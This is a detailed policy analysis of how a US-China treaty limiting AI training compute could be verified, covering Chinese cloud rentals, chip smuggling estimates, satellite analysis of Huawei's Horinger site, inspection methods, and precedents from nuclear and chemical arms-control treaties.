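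ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. But only chips in the same cluster need to exchange data quickly. Engineers in Beijing can start and monitor a run in Malaysia despite a delay of a fraction of a second. The Financial Times report also suggests that training abroad works well enough for Alibaba and ByteDance to choose it.

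Who runs a data center determines what American records could show about it. The largest uncertain item in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Because Oracle is an American company, the US government can obtain its records on ByteDance even though the chips are in Malaysia.

The same applies when a Chinese company rents inside the United States. TweakTown's *Loophole* repeats an older report by The Information that ByteDance had rented Nvidia chips there from Oracle, and that state-owned China Telecom had made similar moves with other providers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. So American records might reveal some of the Chinese state's work as well as private companies' work.

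But Chinese companies also rent from providers that are not American:

- ByteDance plans to use 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia that Aolani Cloud will own and run, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Tom's Hardware. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. The Decoder reports that Aolani has a holding company in the Cayman Islands and a Singaporean investor, and has leased H100s to ByteDance since February 2025.
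- Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Those could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 11 weeks.

Aolani and the Japanese company should have ordinary customer records, but Washington cannot demand them as it can demand Oracle's. It would have to ask the companies or their governments for them, or use its control over chip exports. ChinaTalk suggests making Nvidia tell the US government who uses its chips at foreign cloud companies in Southeast Asia. That might reveal the customer's name, but Nvidia does not bill by the chip-hour and would not normally know how long a customer used the chips.

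For some sites, even the owner of the chips is unclear. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a data center in Johor with an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents whose owner is unknown. That is more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the computing power that Chinese companies access remotely. If an American company owned the chips and rented them to ByteDance, this one site could greatly increase what Washington can see.

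When the provider is American, these rentals reverse the objection by exposing Chinese training to Washington. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years, so this visibility could last into the 2030s. It would help most against a company that broke the limit carelessly, because a Chinese developer that broke it deliberately, or with Beijing's approval, would probably avoid Oracle and train in China.

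### State-owned clouds and local-government centers

The Chinese state owns the country's three big telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, all of which rent out computing power. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that China Mobile has contracts for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centers, although much of that capacity may not be built yet.

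Local governments have added many smaller centers. A national programme, "East Data, West Compute", encourages construction in western provinces, where electricity is cheap. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, counts more than 30 cities developing such sites. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider and SCSP, a non-profit that works on competition with China, identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centers announced before March 2025. Of these, 106 were at least partly operating. The list includes private and public sites, but 77 of the 318 organisations directly involved were government bodies, most of them local.

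A typical center on that list would be too small for a very large training run. Strider and SCSP found capacity figures for 94 of the operating sites, totaling about 350,000 petaFLOPS. One petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly one H100. The average site therefore had the capacity of about 3,700 H100s and would need about two years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate is rough because the figures mix number formats and include unbuilt parts of some sites. A few sites are much larger than average.

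Many of these centers stood idle or ran at 20 to 30 percent of capacity in 2025, according to a Reuters investigation cited in Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*. Local governments had built them assuming that state companies and agencies would buy the computing power. Over 18 months, they and other developers scrapped more than 100 projects, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

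Use may have risen since then, as China's official total for AI computing power grew 177 percent in the year to June 2026. But in September an engineer at a government research academy told a conference that the focus of policy was shifting from building facilities to whether companies could find and use them, according to China Daily. This suggests the problem remains.

A developer would struggle to combine the idle capacity for one large run, because some centers use Nvidia chips and others Huawei's, with different software, and many have slow connections. Tom's Hardware describes these as obstacles even to the much simpler task of selling spare capacity through one national platform.

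Some large Chinese models have been trained on state-run machines. Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up in 2018, helped Huawei develop its PanGu models and released one of its own, according to MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*. These models were notable in their day, but there seems to be no public report that any of the seven developers trained its best recent model at a local-government center. A state telecom might be one of MiniMax's unnamed suppliers. ChinaTalk identifies China Telecom's Ningxia branch as a customer of Zhipu, so the known payments there go from the telecom to the developer.

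### The reported 2-trillion-yuan plan

The state's share of Chinese AI computing may soon grow. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, from unnamed sources, that China planned to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centers (covered in Nieuws.nl's *China bouwt landelijk netwerk van AI-datacenters*, 2026). Capacity's *China plans $295bn state-directed AI buildout* (2026) adds that China Mobile, China Telecom and other state firms would operate most of the sites, and that domestic suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of technology such as AI chips.

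The 2 trillion yuan excludes spending by Alibaba, Tencent and other private companies, so state firms would not necessarily run most of China's new data centers. The plan is modest by American standards. Capacity notes that US companies including Meta and Microsoft were setting aside $725 billion for AI investment in 2026 alone, though data centers cost less to build in China.

In June, the Business Times' *China prepares 2 trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* (2026) described government agencies as still drafting the plan, and Beijing does not appear to have announced its adoption since. In September the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a five-year plan for the communications sector. It provides for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure by the end of 2030 and would raise AI computing power to about 4.5 times its June 2026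 level. The 2 trillion yuan might be part of that sum, but China Daily's account of the MIIT plan does not mention a separate network run by state firms.

If Beijing goes ahead, more Chinese developers may train on state-owned clouds, which would leave more customer records in the state's hands.

### What China already records

China could offer cloud records for much of its training, because Zhipu's and MiniMax's suppliers bill their customers, as do the state telecoms. Subsidies probably create more records. Strider and SCSP report that Shanghai pays 10 percent of the rent for companies that train large models on computing resources in the city. To pay this, officials would almost certainly need to see who had rented what, and some evidence of the purpose.

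The central government has also worked on a national system for monitoring computing power. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which five other government bodies signed, called for a common way to identify computing resources, to be tried on ministerial and provincial platforms. It also called for monitoring of computing networks and how full data centers were. In September 2026 the ministry announced that it had achieved "integrated, coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide", according to China Daily.

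The announcement does not specify what the system monitors. Its main purpose seems to be to match idle capacity with customers, so the ministry would need to know where the chips are, what type they are and how busy they are, but not which company was training which model. It is also unclear whether the system covers chips that Alibaba or DeepSeek uses entirely for its own work, since that capacity is not for sale. Military clusters seem even less likely to be in a civilian ministry's database.

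Even so, such a list would be a useful start on an opening declaration. China may be further along with one than the United States, which dropped its reporting rule for large clusters before the rule took effect.

| Where a Chinese developer trains | Does an outside provider have customer records? | Which government could most easily get them? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese private cloud | Yes | China |
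| Chinese state-owned cloud | Almost certainly | China |
| Its own cluster | No, only the developer has logs | China, if it demands the logs |
| American-run cloud, in any country | Yes | United States |
| Other foreign cloud | Yes | The provider's home country or the host country |
| Chinese military cluster | No, though the military may keep logs | China |

Where records exist in China, Washington's difficulty is obtaining them and knowing whether to trust them. A treaty could require Beijing to share a Chinese cloud company's bills, perhaps with customers' names removed, in return for the same from American companies. American inspectors could then check the bills against readings from the data center. Alibaba's records could still exist if Beijing refused to share them, but a developer or an army that uses its own chips would have no such records.

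### Military ties

Strider and SCSP describe the Chinese army as "a central beneficiary" of the country's new AI data centers and software. Their best-known figure is that at least 88 of 856 organisations involved in the construction had ties to the military, the defence industry or entities under US sanctions. The 856 include the parent companies of the firms directly involved, so some of them may have had no part in running a data center. The 88 fall into three overlapping groups:

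| Type of tie | Organisations | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 59 | For example, registering as a supplier to the army or appearing on a US list of Chinese military companies |
| Defence industry | 53 | For example, a procurement relationship with a state arms maker |
| US restrictions | 29 | Owning, belonging to, supplying or buying from an organisation on a US restricted list |

A tie of this kind shows that a company does business with the armed forces or with someone who does, but not that the armed forces use the company's data center, let alone train large models there. A registered supplier might, for example, sell office software to the army. Most of the big American cloud companies would have military ties by the same standard, because they provide classified services to the US government.

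The study also offers more direct evidence. The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, which two state-owned companies set up with Huawei, advertises "smart military" services that include drone development and database management. That makes it a plausible place for military computing, though an advertisement does not prove that the army bought anything. The center also serves civilian customers, so it should have accounts that distinguish between customers. Beijing would have an obvious reason to keep any military accounts secret, just as Washington would with Amazon's classified services.

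Military AI does not always require a frontier training run. Strider and SCSP describe Tianji, a Chinese system for tasks such as missile defence and intelligence analysis, which is built partly on a leading American language model. Adapting an existing model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch, so a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would probably not affect such work, wherever it took place.

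None of this evidence links a frontier training run to a Chinese military cluster. But Strider and SCSP relied on public material and Strider's own data on business relationships, and a secret cluster with no outside suppliers of computing might not appear in either. The ties they counted are therefore little evidence either way about whether the army has such a cluster.

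## Whether false or missing declarations would be caught

A state could cheat by misreporting what a declared cluster does, or by leaving a cluster out of its declaration. Baker and colleagues give verifiers a separate task for each. At known data centers, a verifier has to confirm that developers trained their models as they say they did, and that the declared work accounts for all of the chips' time. The verifier also has to make sure that nobody has a hidden data center or a large number of chips scattered across small sites.

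### Checking what a declared cluster does

Inspectors could begin counting chips as soon as a treaty let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that they also install security cameras to make sure no declared chips leave the building. The count should expose a state that declared 50,000 chips when it had 80,000, but it would not catch a state that declared all 80,000 and lied about how it used them.

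A verifier can check an operator's declarations by accounting for its chip-hours. The operator keeps a register of every job, and the verifier confirms as many entries as it can. If the unconfirmed hours are too few for a banned training run, the operator has complied. At 40 percent of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million hours on H100s. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so the verifier would have to confirm at least 68 percent of them to rule out such a run. In practice it would need to confirm more, because a developer could spread a run over several clusters or continue it into the next quarter.

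A verifier can confirm an entry by repeating part of the job on other chips and comparing the results. The repeat could run in a jointly trusted data center like the one Harack and colleagues propose. Power meters at the original site could then help show whether the confirmed jobs account for all of the chips' activity. Baker and colleagues list two unsolved problems with this method. An operator might overstate how many chips a job needed and use the spare ones for something else, so the verifier has to work out how efficiently the job could have run. The operator might also design code or data to pass a partial repeat.

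Network taps would copy the data that chips send one another. This data could reveal a training run that the operator had logged as answering users' questions. Both states would vet the taps beforehand, and the analysis would have to keep the data confidential. Researchers still need to show that the data can prove a cluster did only the declared work. Some taps could work with existing chips, but the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chips.

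A cruder option is to make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could check that each group of, say, 128 chips had fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry answers to users but not the much larger flow of data that training across many groups requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as especially promising, because it probably needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. It would suit a data center whose owner had declared no large training runs.

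| Method | What it could show at a declared site | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips there are, and whether any leave | Usable now, given access |
| Limits on network speed | That the chips can't efficiently join a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared jobs add up to the computing done | Could fit existing sites, but the analysis needs research |
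| Network taps | Whether the data between chips match the declared jobs | Could fit some existing chips, but the analysis needs research |
| Security features in chips | What the chips did, in the most detail | Some already in use, but not secure enough against a state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether staff contradict the logs | Usable now, with uncertain results |

Forecasts differ on when the more technical methods will be ready. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one to two years to prepare, while Harack and colleagues think states need about five years before they can verify rules on data center computing. The gap may partly reflect different standards, since building a monitor takes less time than making sure a hostile government can't fool it. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade the technical methods until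 research advances substantially. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore rely mostly on inspectors, cameras and staff.

Any of these methods could work at an in-house cluster as well as at a commercial cloud. If inspectors had the same access everywhere, most of the imbalance between declared clusters would disappear.

### Counting chips to find missing clusters

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than hoping to detect secret data centers, because a developer could spread a run over many unremarkable sites. The chips would still have to come from one of the few companies that can make them. Chip accounting compares the estimated number of chips a country has made or bought with the number it has declared. If the estimate is much higher, some chips are probably missing from the declaration.

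Epoch AI's public estimates show roughly how accurate this can be without confidential records. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales from the company's reported revenue and estimated prices, then allocates the chips to large buyers using analysts' reports and the buyers' own accounts. The American cloud company CoreWeave has published its power capacity and, until the end of 2024, its number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned between 811,000 and 866,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This is about as precise as public accounting gets, yet the difference of 55,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under two months.

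Even for Nvidia, roughly a quarter of the computing power of its chips belongs to owners that Epoch AI does not track individually, including dozens of smaller cloud companies. A government could identify more of these owners by demanding sales records and serial numbers, but it would still have to find out who bought chips second-hand.

Customs records can also show discrepancies. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap would give investigators a reason to ask where the servers came from, though it does not prove smuggling, because customs offices can classify the same shipment differently.

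### Why China's chips are harder to count

Chinese customers have bought about 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia through official channels since 2022, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Huawei's domestic output and smuggled chips probably add more than that, and both are much harder to estimate.

Analysts disagree widely about how many AI chips Huawei makes. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts shipments of its Ascend chips at 507,000 in 2024, mostly the 910B model, and 805,000 in 2025, mostly the newer 910C. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a report of only 200,000 910Bs made in 2024. Even at a third of an H100's performance each, the roughly 300,000 disputed chips would equal about 100,000 H100s. A correct total would still not show who had the chips, because Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's output to Chinese customers as a group.

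Memory supply might provide a second check. Huawei's chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects its supply to be the main limit on Huawei's output until about 2028. A verifier that knew how much of this memory China had made and imported could calculate the most chips Huawei could have finished. Smuggled memory would make that calculation wrong too. Counting new chips at the factories would be easier, since the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes all of Huawei's high-volume chips, but it would miss the chips Huawei has already sold.

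Smuggling adds the most uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and at the top of the range smuggled chips would make up the majority.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first uses indictments and press investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents from legitimate buyers. Investigators may have noticed anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of such diversions, so the implied totals differ eightfold. The second is based on sellers inside China. For 2024, the model assumes roughly 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Because both numbers are uncertain, multiplying them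 gives an even wider range, from 230,000 to 2.3 million over the two years. Epoch AI combined the two estimates, with more weight on the diversions because some indictments give specific quantities.

The Chinese government may not know where all these chips are either. Epoch AI notes that selling them is legal inside China, so the owners would have little to fear from their own government. But they might worry that declaring the chips would bring American sanctions. Unless the United States promised not to punish them, some would probably not declare them, and American analysts might wrongly conclude that the Chinese government was cheating.

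Chip accounting would reveal more about the United States than about China. Beijing can learn much about American chips from Nvidia's accounts and its customers' financial filings, while Washington has no comparable records for Huawei or for smugglers. ChinaTalk's estimate of the total computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad, has a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents.

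### The Horinger test

Satellite images avoid some of these problems, because they show a building whether or not anyone has reported its chips. Cottier and Bye (2026) used them in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* to measure Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China.

1. They studied the cooling equipment on each building. The number, type and size of the units indicate how much heat they can remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside can use. Four buildings with dense cooling had an estimated capacity of 286 megawatts.
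2. They excluded the campus's North zone. Its buildings are nearly identical but have far fewer cooling towers, so they are unlikely to contain powerful AI chips.
3. They looked for signs of activity. Moving fans leave coloured "ghosts" in satellite images, and one picture seemed to show water vapor above a cooling tower. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running.
4. They inferred the chips from estimates of what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened.

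This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates 1.112 million H100-equivalents for SpaceX's site in Memphis, so Horinger has about 7 percent as much computing power.

Images taken over several years also gave early warning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) records that land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025. A government that saw a similar site going up would have more than a year to ask about it before any training began. It would have less warning if the other side put chips into an existing data center.

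The images are much less informative about the chips. The 90 percent range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or between about 3 and 13 percent of Colossus 2. The images could not show that a Chinese declaration of 60,000 was too low or that one of 120,000 was too high. A verifier also can't tell from them whether the chips are being used to train a model or to answer questions.

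The result also depends on chip accounting, because it takes Huawei's sales as an input. If analysts have missed a large part of Huawei's production, they may also be wrong about the mix of chips at Horinger. The estimate of the power in use also relies on a report that about 76 percent of the server racks in the area are occupied. An inspector who walked through the buildings could replace both assumptions with a count.

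Horinger was an easy test because nobody tried to hide it. Construction began with an official ceremony, and the local government announced when one building was complete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* makes a good case that the cooling equipment of very large data centers is hard to conceal, but smaller data centers may look like any other commercial building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several methods for checking future AI agreements, which seems about right.

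Outsiders can't always check one another's findings either. In an older database of more than 500 clusters, Epoch AI withholds both the names of Chinese sites and the links to evidence, to protect its sources. It also rounds the sites' specifications to one significant figure, so an entry of 20,000 chips could mean 15,000 to 25,000. Its newer directory names some Chinese sites, including Horinger.

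### Staff and intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of their six layers of verification because a state can use spies, hacking or intercepted communications without its rival's permission. But a government that suspected a hidden cluster would have to choose between showing its evidence and protecting its sources, and a third country would struggle to judge whether the accusation was true.

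Whistleblowers and interviews could help catch both false and missing declarations. An engineer might know that a declared cluster's logs are false, and a builder or supplier might know of a cluster missing from the list. The chance that someone talks depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips needs many workers, while a few trusted employees could run a hundred chips.

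Interviewers can compare several people's accounts and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues also mention better lie-detection technology, but warn that governments could abuse it. Nobody knows how well staff would lie if their government had prepared them. But these methods need no new hardware, and they could reveal a military cluster that appears in no company's records.

### The training limit and the evidence it requires

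How small a cluster these methods have to find depends on the training limit. At 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40 percent utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.26 × 10²² operations in a year. Dividing the limit by that number gives the cluster needed to reach it in 12 months:

| Training limit | H100s needed for a one-year run | Approximate power, with cooling | Share of 2 million H100-equivalents |
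|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 0.12 megawatts | 0.004% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | 12 megawatts | 0.4% |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 800,000 | 1,200 megawatts | 40% |

The last column assumes that China has 2 million H100-equivalents in total, because Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about a third of the country's computing power.

If the limit were 10²⁸ FLOP, chip accounting and satellites might be enough to catch a hidden cluster. A cluster large enough to break that limit would need two-fifths of China's estimated chips and far more power than Horinger uses. Even if it were spread over ten sites, each would need about 120 megawatts.

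A limit of 10²⁶ is much harder to check from outside. The 90 percent range for the number of smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, enough for more than 160 clusters of 8,000. The first AI building at Horinger uses about 42 megawatts for its computers alone, so a 12-megawatt site would be far less conspicuous. A verifier would need accurate sales records, the right to inspect suspicious buildings, and probably some help from informants. If it relied on better accounting alone, it could leave less than half a percent of China's chips unexplained.

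Enforcing the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would mean detecting clusters of 80 H100s, which fit in ten ordinary eight-chip servers and use about as much electricity as 100 American homes. Satellites are unlikely to pick them out. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are for uses of thousands of chips over several months, so they don't cover a cluster this small. States could enforce such a limit only by moving nearly all chips to monitored sites, and even then they would depend heavily on informants to find the rest.

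A patient violator could use even fewer chips and train for longer. But if a state hid a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just above the limit, its model would probably be no more dangerous than others already in use unless it had better data or training methods. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The violations that matter most would tend to need larger clusters, which are easier to find.

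### How much a hidden cluster would matter

The AI Futures Project's Plan A allows that verifiers might miss something. In one branch, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of these are used for AI research and development. The hidden project has 0.25 percent of the world's computing power, or 0.5 percent as much as the open projects use for research. If progress depended on computing power alone, the hidden project would need a year to do what the open projects did in about two days.

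Progress also depends on training methods, which a hidden project could copy if they leaked. Extra chips can't leak this way, so Plan A tries to reduce the risk by letting the open projects advance mainly through more chips while both governments restrict research into better methods. *Introducing Plan A* reports that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, similarly argues in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

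The AI Futures Project also expects the chance of discovery to rise over time. It is very confident that no hidden project exists by 2040 in the scenario, because verifiers have better lie detectors and can monitor AI work without exposing secrets. It thinks verifiers would probably find a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents even without those tools, though it is less sure of this.

The team's figures for the size of a hidden project vary considerably. A separate analysis estimates, with an 80 percent range, that a competent Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the deal could hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without leaving clear proof for Washington. Its median was at one point 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for later detection, three times the number in the scenario's branch. Alexander uses 1.5 percent, or 3 million if the world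 had 200 million. Team members had different intuitions about hidden projects during the writing and remain very uncertain. They worry much more about a deal that starts late, when AI is already doing much of the research and a small head start could grow quickly.

The physical size of such a project gives some hope of finding it. Excluding cooling, Horinger's Huawei computers use about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and Colossus 2's Nvidia computers use about 0.85. A hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need roughly 1,050 megawatts with Huawei's chips or 425 with Nvidia's latest. Huawei's lower efficiency would make a hidden Chinese cluster easier to notice, unless the project used smuggled Nvidia chips or spread its chips across many sites.

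Although 500,000 H100-equivalents is small compared with 200 million, a cluster of that size could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under six days. Plan A mainly needs to stop a hidden project from overtaking the open ones, so it may be able to tolerate one with a small share of the world's chips. A treaty that tries to keep everyone below a fixed limit could not, because the open projects would have to stop at 10²⁶ FLOP while the hidden one continued. A hidden cluster of a given size gives a larger advantage when the limit on everyone else is stricter.

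If training needed less computing power, smaller clusters would matter too. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²³, and training it in a year would require 33 H100s instead of 8,000. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that an agreement between rivals who don't trust each other would stop working once academic-scale hardware could train a dangerous model. Alexander thinks governments could slow the improvement of chips and training methods fairly easily, but stopping it might take measures that look authoritarian. He would rather use the decade or two that verification might last to make AI safe. A treaty could instead lower its limit every year, but at 4 × 10²³ FLOP the verifiers would have to find clusters of a few dozen chips.

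## How earlier treaties dealt with unequal inspection burdens

Governments have accepted arms inspections that fell much more heavily on some countries than on others, usually in return for concessions. Some got a promise that the other side would volunteer for inspections, and others got limits on what inspectors could see. But in 2001 the United States rejected an inspection system for biological weapons, partly because it expected most of the visits would be in the wrong countries.

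Treaties on missiles, uranium and chemical weapons are better evidence of what governments will accept than of what would work at a data center. Inspectors can measure a missile, but a cluster's operator can switch it within hours from answering users' questions to training a model. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also draw lessons from past cooperation, but they caution that verification methods for AI vary in maturity and need more testing.

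### Nuclear inspections for some states only

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, divides its members into two classes. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire any, and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their peaceful nuclear activities. Under these checks, called safeguards, the IAEA audits a country's records of its nuclear material and sends inspectors to confirm them. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-armed members to accept safeguards.

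Industrial countries without nuclear weapons complained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal inspections would hurt their companies. An inspector might interrupt work at a West German fuel plant or learn its trade secrets, while an American competitor ran no such risk. According to Goldschmidt's *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, West Germany and Japan were the main countries to raise the danger of industrial espionage. In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence chief reported widespread hostility to the treaty in West Germany, even though the cabinet had apparently agreed in principle not to oppose it (Hughes, 1967, *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*). A declassified American assessment in the National Security Archive describes the fear that IAEA inspectors from Communist countries would spy on Western nuclear technology.

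Negotiators tried and failed to write safeguards for the nuclear-armed states into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation says in its history, *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, that the dispute had become a serious obstacle by late 1967. On 2 December President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect "all nuclear activities in the United States" except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. The Soviet Union refused to do so under any circumstances, but it signed a limited agreement with the IAEA in 1985, and China signed one in 1988.

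The State Department history calls the American and British offers instrumental in winning over the main industrial countries, and notes that West Germany and Japan publicly stressed their importance. But the Japan Times' *U.S. clashed over IAEA inspections in 1960s* (2012), citing Japanese diplomatic papers, reports that Japan was still demanding equality with the nuclear-armed states in 1969. When the United States resisted, Japan asked instead for the same treatment as Euratom, the European nuclear organisation, which had its own inspectors. West Germany ratified the treaty only in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

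Euratom's members wanted its inspections to replace the IAEA's. The Soviet Union objected that this would partly let the Germans inspect themselves. Under the compromise Goldschmidt describes, the IAEA treated Euratom's system like a national one and verified its findings. A similar division of labour could work for AI clusters, with a national regulator collecting the records and foreign inspectors checking a sample. The foreign inspectors would still need access, because without it states would be inspecting themselves, as the Soviet Union feared Germany would.

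Inspected countries also won limits on the inspections. An IAEA account lists a ceiling on the amount of inspection, a rule that states had to supply only the minimum information, and a duty to protect commercial secrets. A state could also reject individual inspectors. These concessions required very little of the nuclear-armed states and directly addressed the complaint about espionage.

### What the American offer delivered

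A committee of nearly 50 governments realised that the eligible American and British sites would be as numerous as all the sites in countries without nuclear weapons, so applying the offer in full would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget. Australia proposed concentrating full inspections on sites that had advanced designs or mattered most to international competition. West Germany, Italy and Japan endorsed this, which suggests that they cared more about exposing their competitors to the same risk than about having every American reactor inspected.

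Under the resulting agreement, the United States lists the sites it decides have no direct national security significance. The IAEA chooses which of the listed sites to inspect and must follow the same procedures as in Japan or West Germany. The United States can remove a site from the list at any time if the site takes on national security work.

The U.S.–IAEA safeguards agreement took effect in December 1980 with more than 200 eligible sites. In early 1981 the IAEA selected two commercial reactors and one fuel plant, and it switched to different facilities about every two years until 1988. According to *U.S.–IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission page last updated in December 2020, the eligible list had by then included over 250 sites licensed by the commission, and the IAEA had inspected 12 of them, less than 5 percent, in four decades.

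Goldschmidt compared the US offer of IAEA inspections to letting a traveller choose which suitcases to show customs officers. He also doubted that the IAEA would spend much on inspections with no practical value. The inspections could do little to catch violations, because the agreement put no limits on how the United States used its nuclear material. Their purpose was to show other countries that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage.

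An American president could make a similar offer about AI clusters. It might help reassure countries such as France or Indonesia, which worry that American companies would escape checks that their own companies had to accept. It would reassure China much less. If both countries had agreed to the same limit on training, each would want evidence that the other was complying, and Beijing would be most suspicious of the clusters Washington left off the list.

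One part of the arrangement, letting inspectors choose from a long list, would still be useful between rivals because an operator couldn't know which cluster they would select next. Surprise visits to sensitive equipment also have a precedent. From August 1983 to July 1985, the IAEA carried out safeguards at a gas centrifuge plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, including a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls.

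### Inspections after Iraq's undeclared programme

For two decades, inspections in non-nuclear states concentrated on the material and sites that governments had declared, a weakness that would also affect a treaty based on cloud records. Iraq had a full safeguards agreement, yet after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that it had been working secretly on a nuclear weapon. According to an IAEA text republished by Iran Watch, this discovery and later events in North Korea showed that verification also had to cover undeclared activities.

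Some of the improvements fitted within existing agreements, but others required new legal authority. In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The state must then report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice. They can also test surface samples for traces of uranium or plutonium.

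The Additional Protocol did not remove the imbalance between states with and without nuclear weapons. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 18 November 1977* lists the American version as a 2009 addition to the safeguards agreement. That version keeps an exclusion for activities of direct national security significance. Because the protocol is voluntary, countries without nuclear weapons can also refuse the extra inspections. Brazil's National Strategy of Defence (2008) ruled out new commitments under the NPT until the nuclear-armed states made progress on disarmament. This is some evidence that an uneven arrangement can survive for decades and still make later improvements harder.

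In AI, the production and sales records used in chip accounting are the equivalent of reports on the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Visits to undeclared sites would also be useful, but inspectors could not tell from a surface sample whether a computer had trained a model the week before.

### One set of rules for chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member state, with no exempt class. It requires declarations from private companies as well as governments, so a pesticide maker might have to report a chemical that a government could also turn into a nerve agent.

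The duty to declare depends on the chemical and the quantity. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) gives some of the thresholds. The strictest category, Schedule 1, covers chemical weapons and their closest ingredients, and a plant that makes less than 100 grams of them a year need not declare them. For some Schedule 2 chemicals, the threshold is one tonne. Plants that could make a listed chemical but don't are exempt from these declarations.

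The Chemical Weapons Convention applied the same inspection rules to all its members, but the burden was unequal because their chemical industries differ in size. Pearson and colleagues report that routine inspections directly affected fewer than 40 percent of members. For plants in the less dangerous categories, the convention limits the inspections a country can receive each year to three plus 5 percent of its declared plants, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 20 such plants could therefore face up to four inspections a year, or one for every five plants, while a country with 1,000 could face at most 20, or one for every 50.

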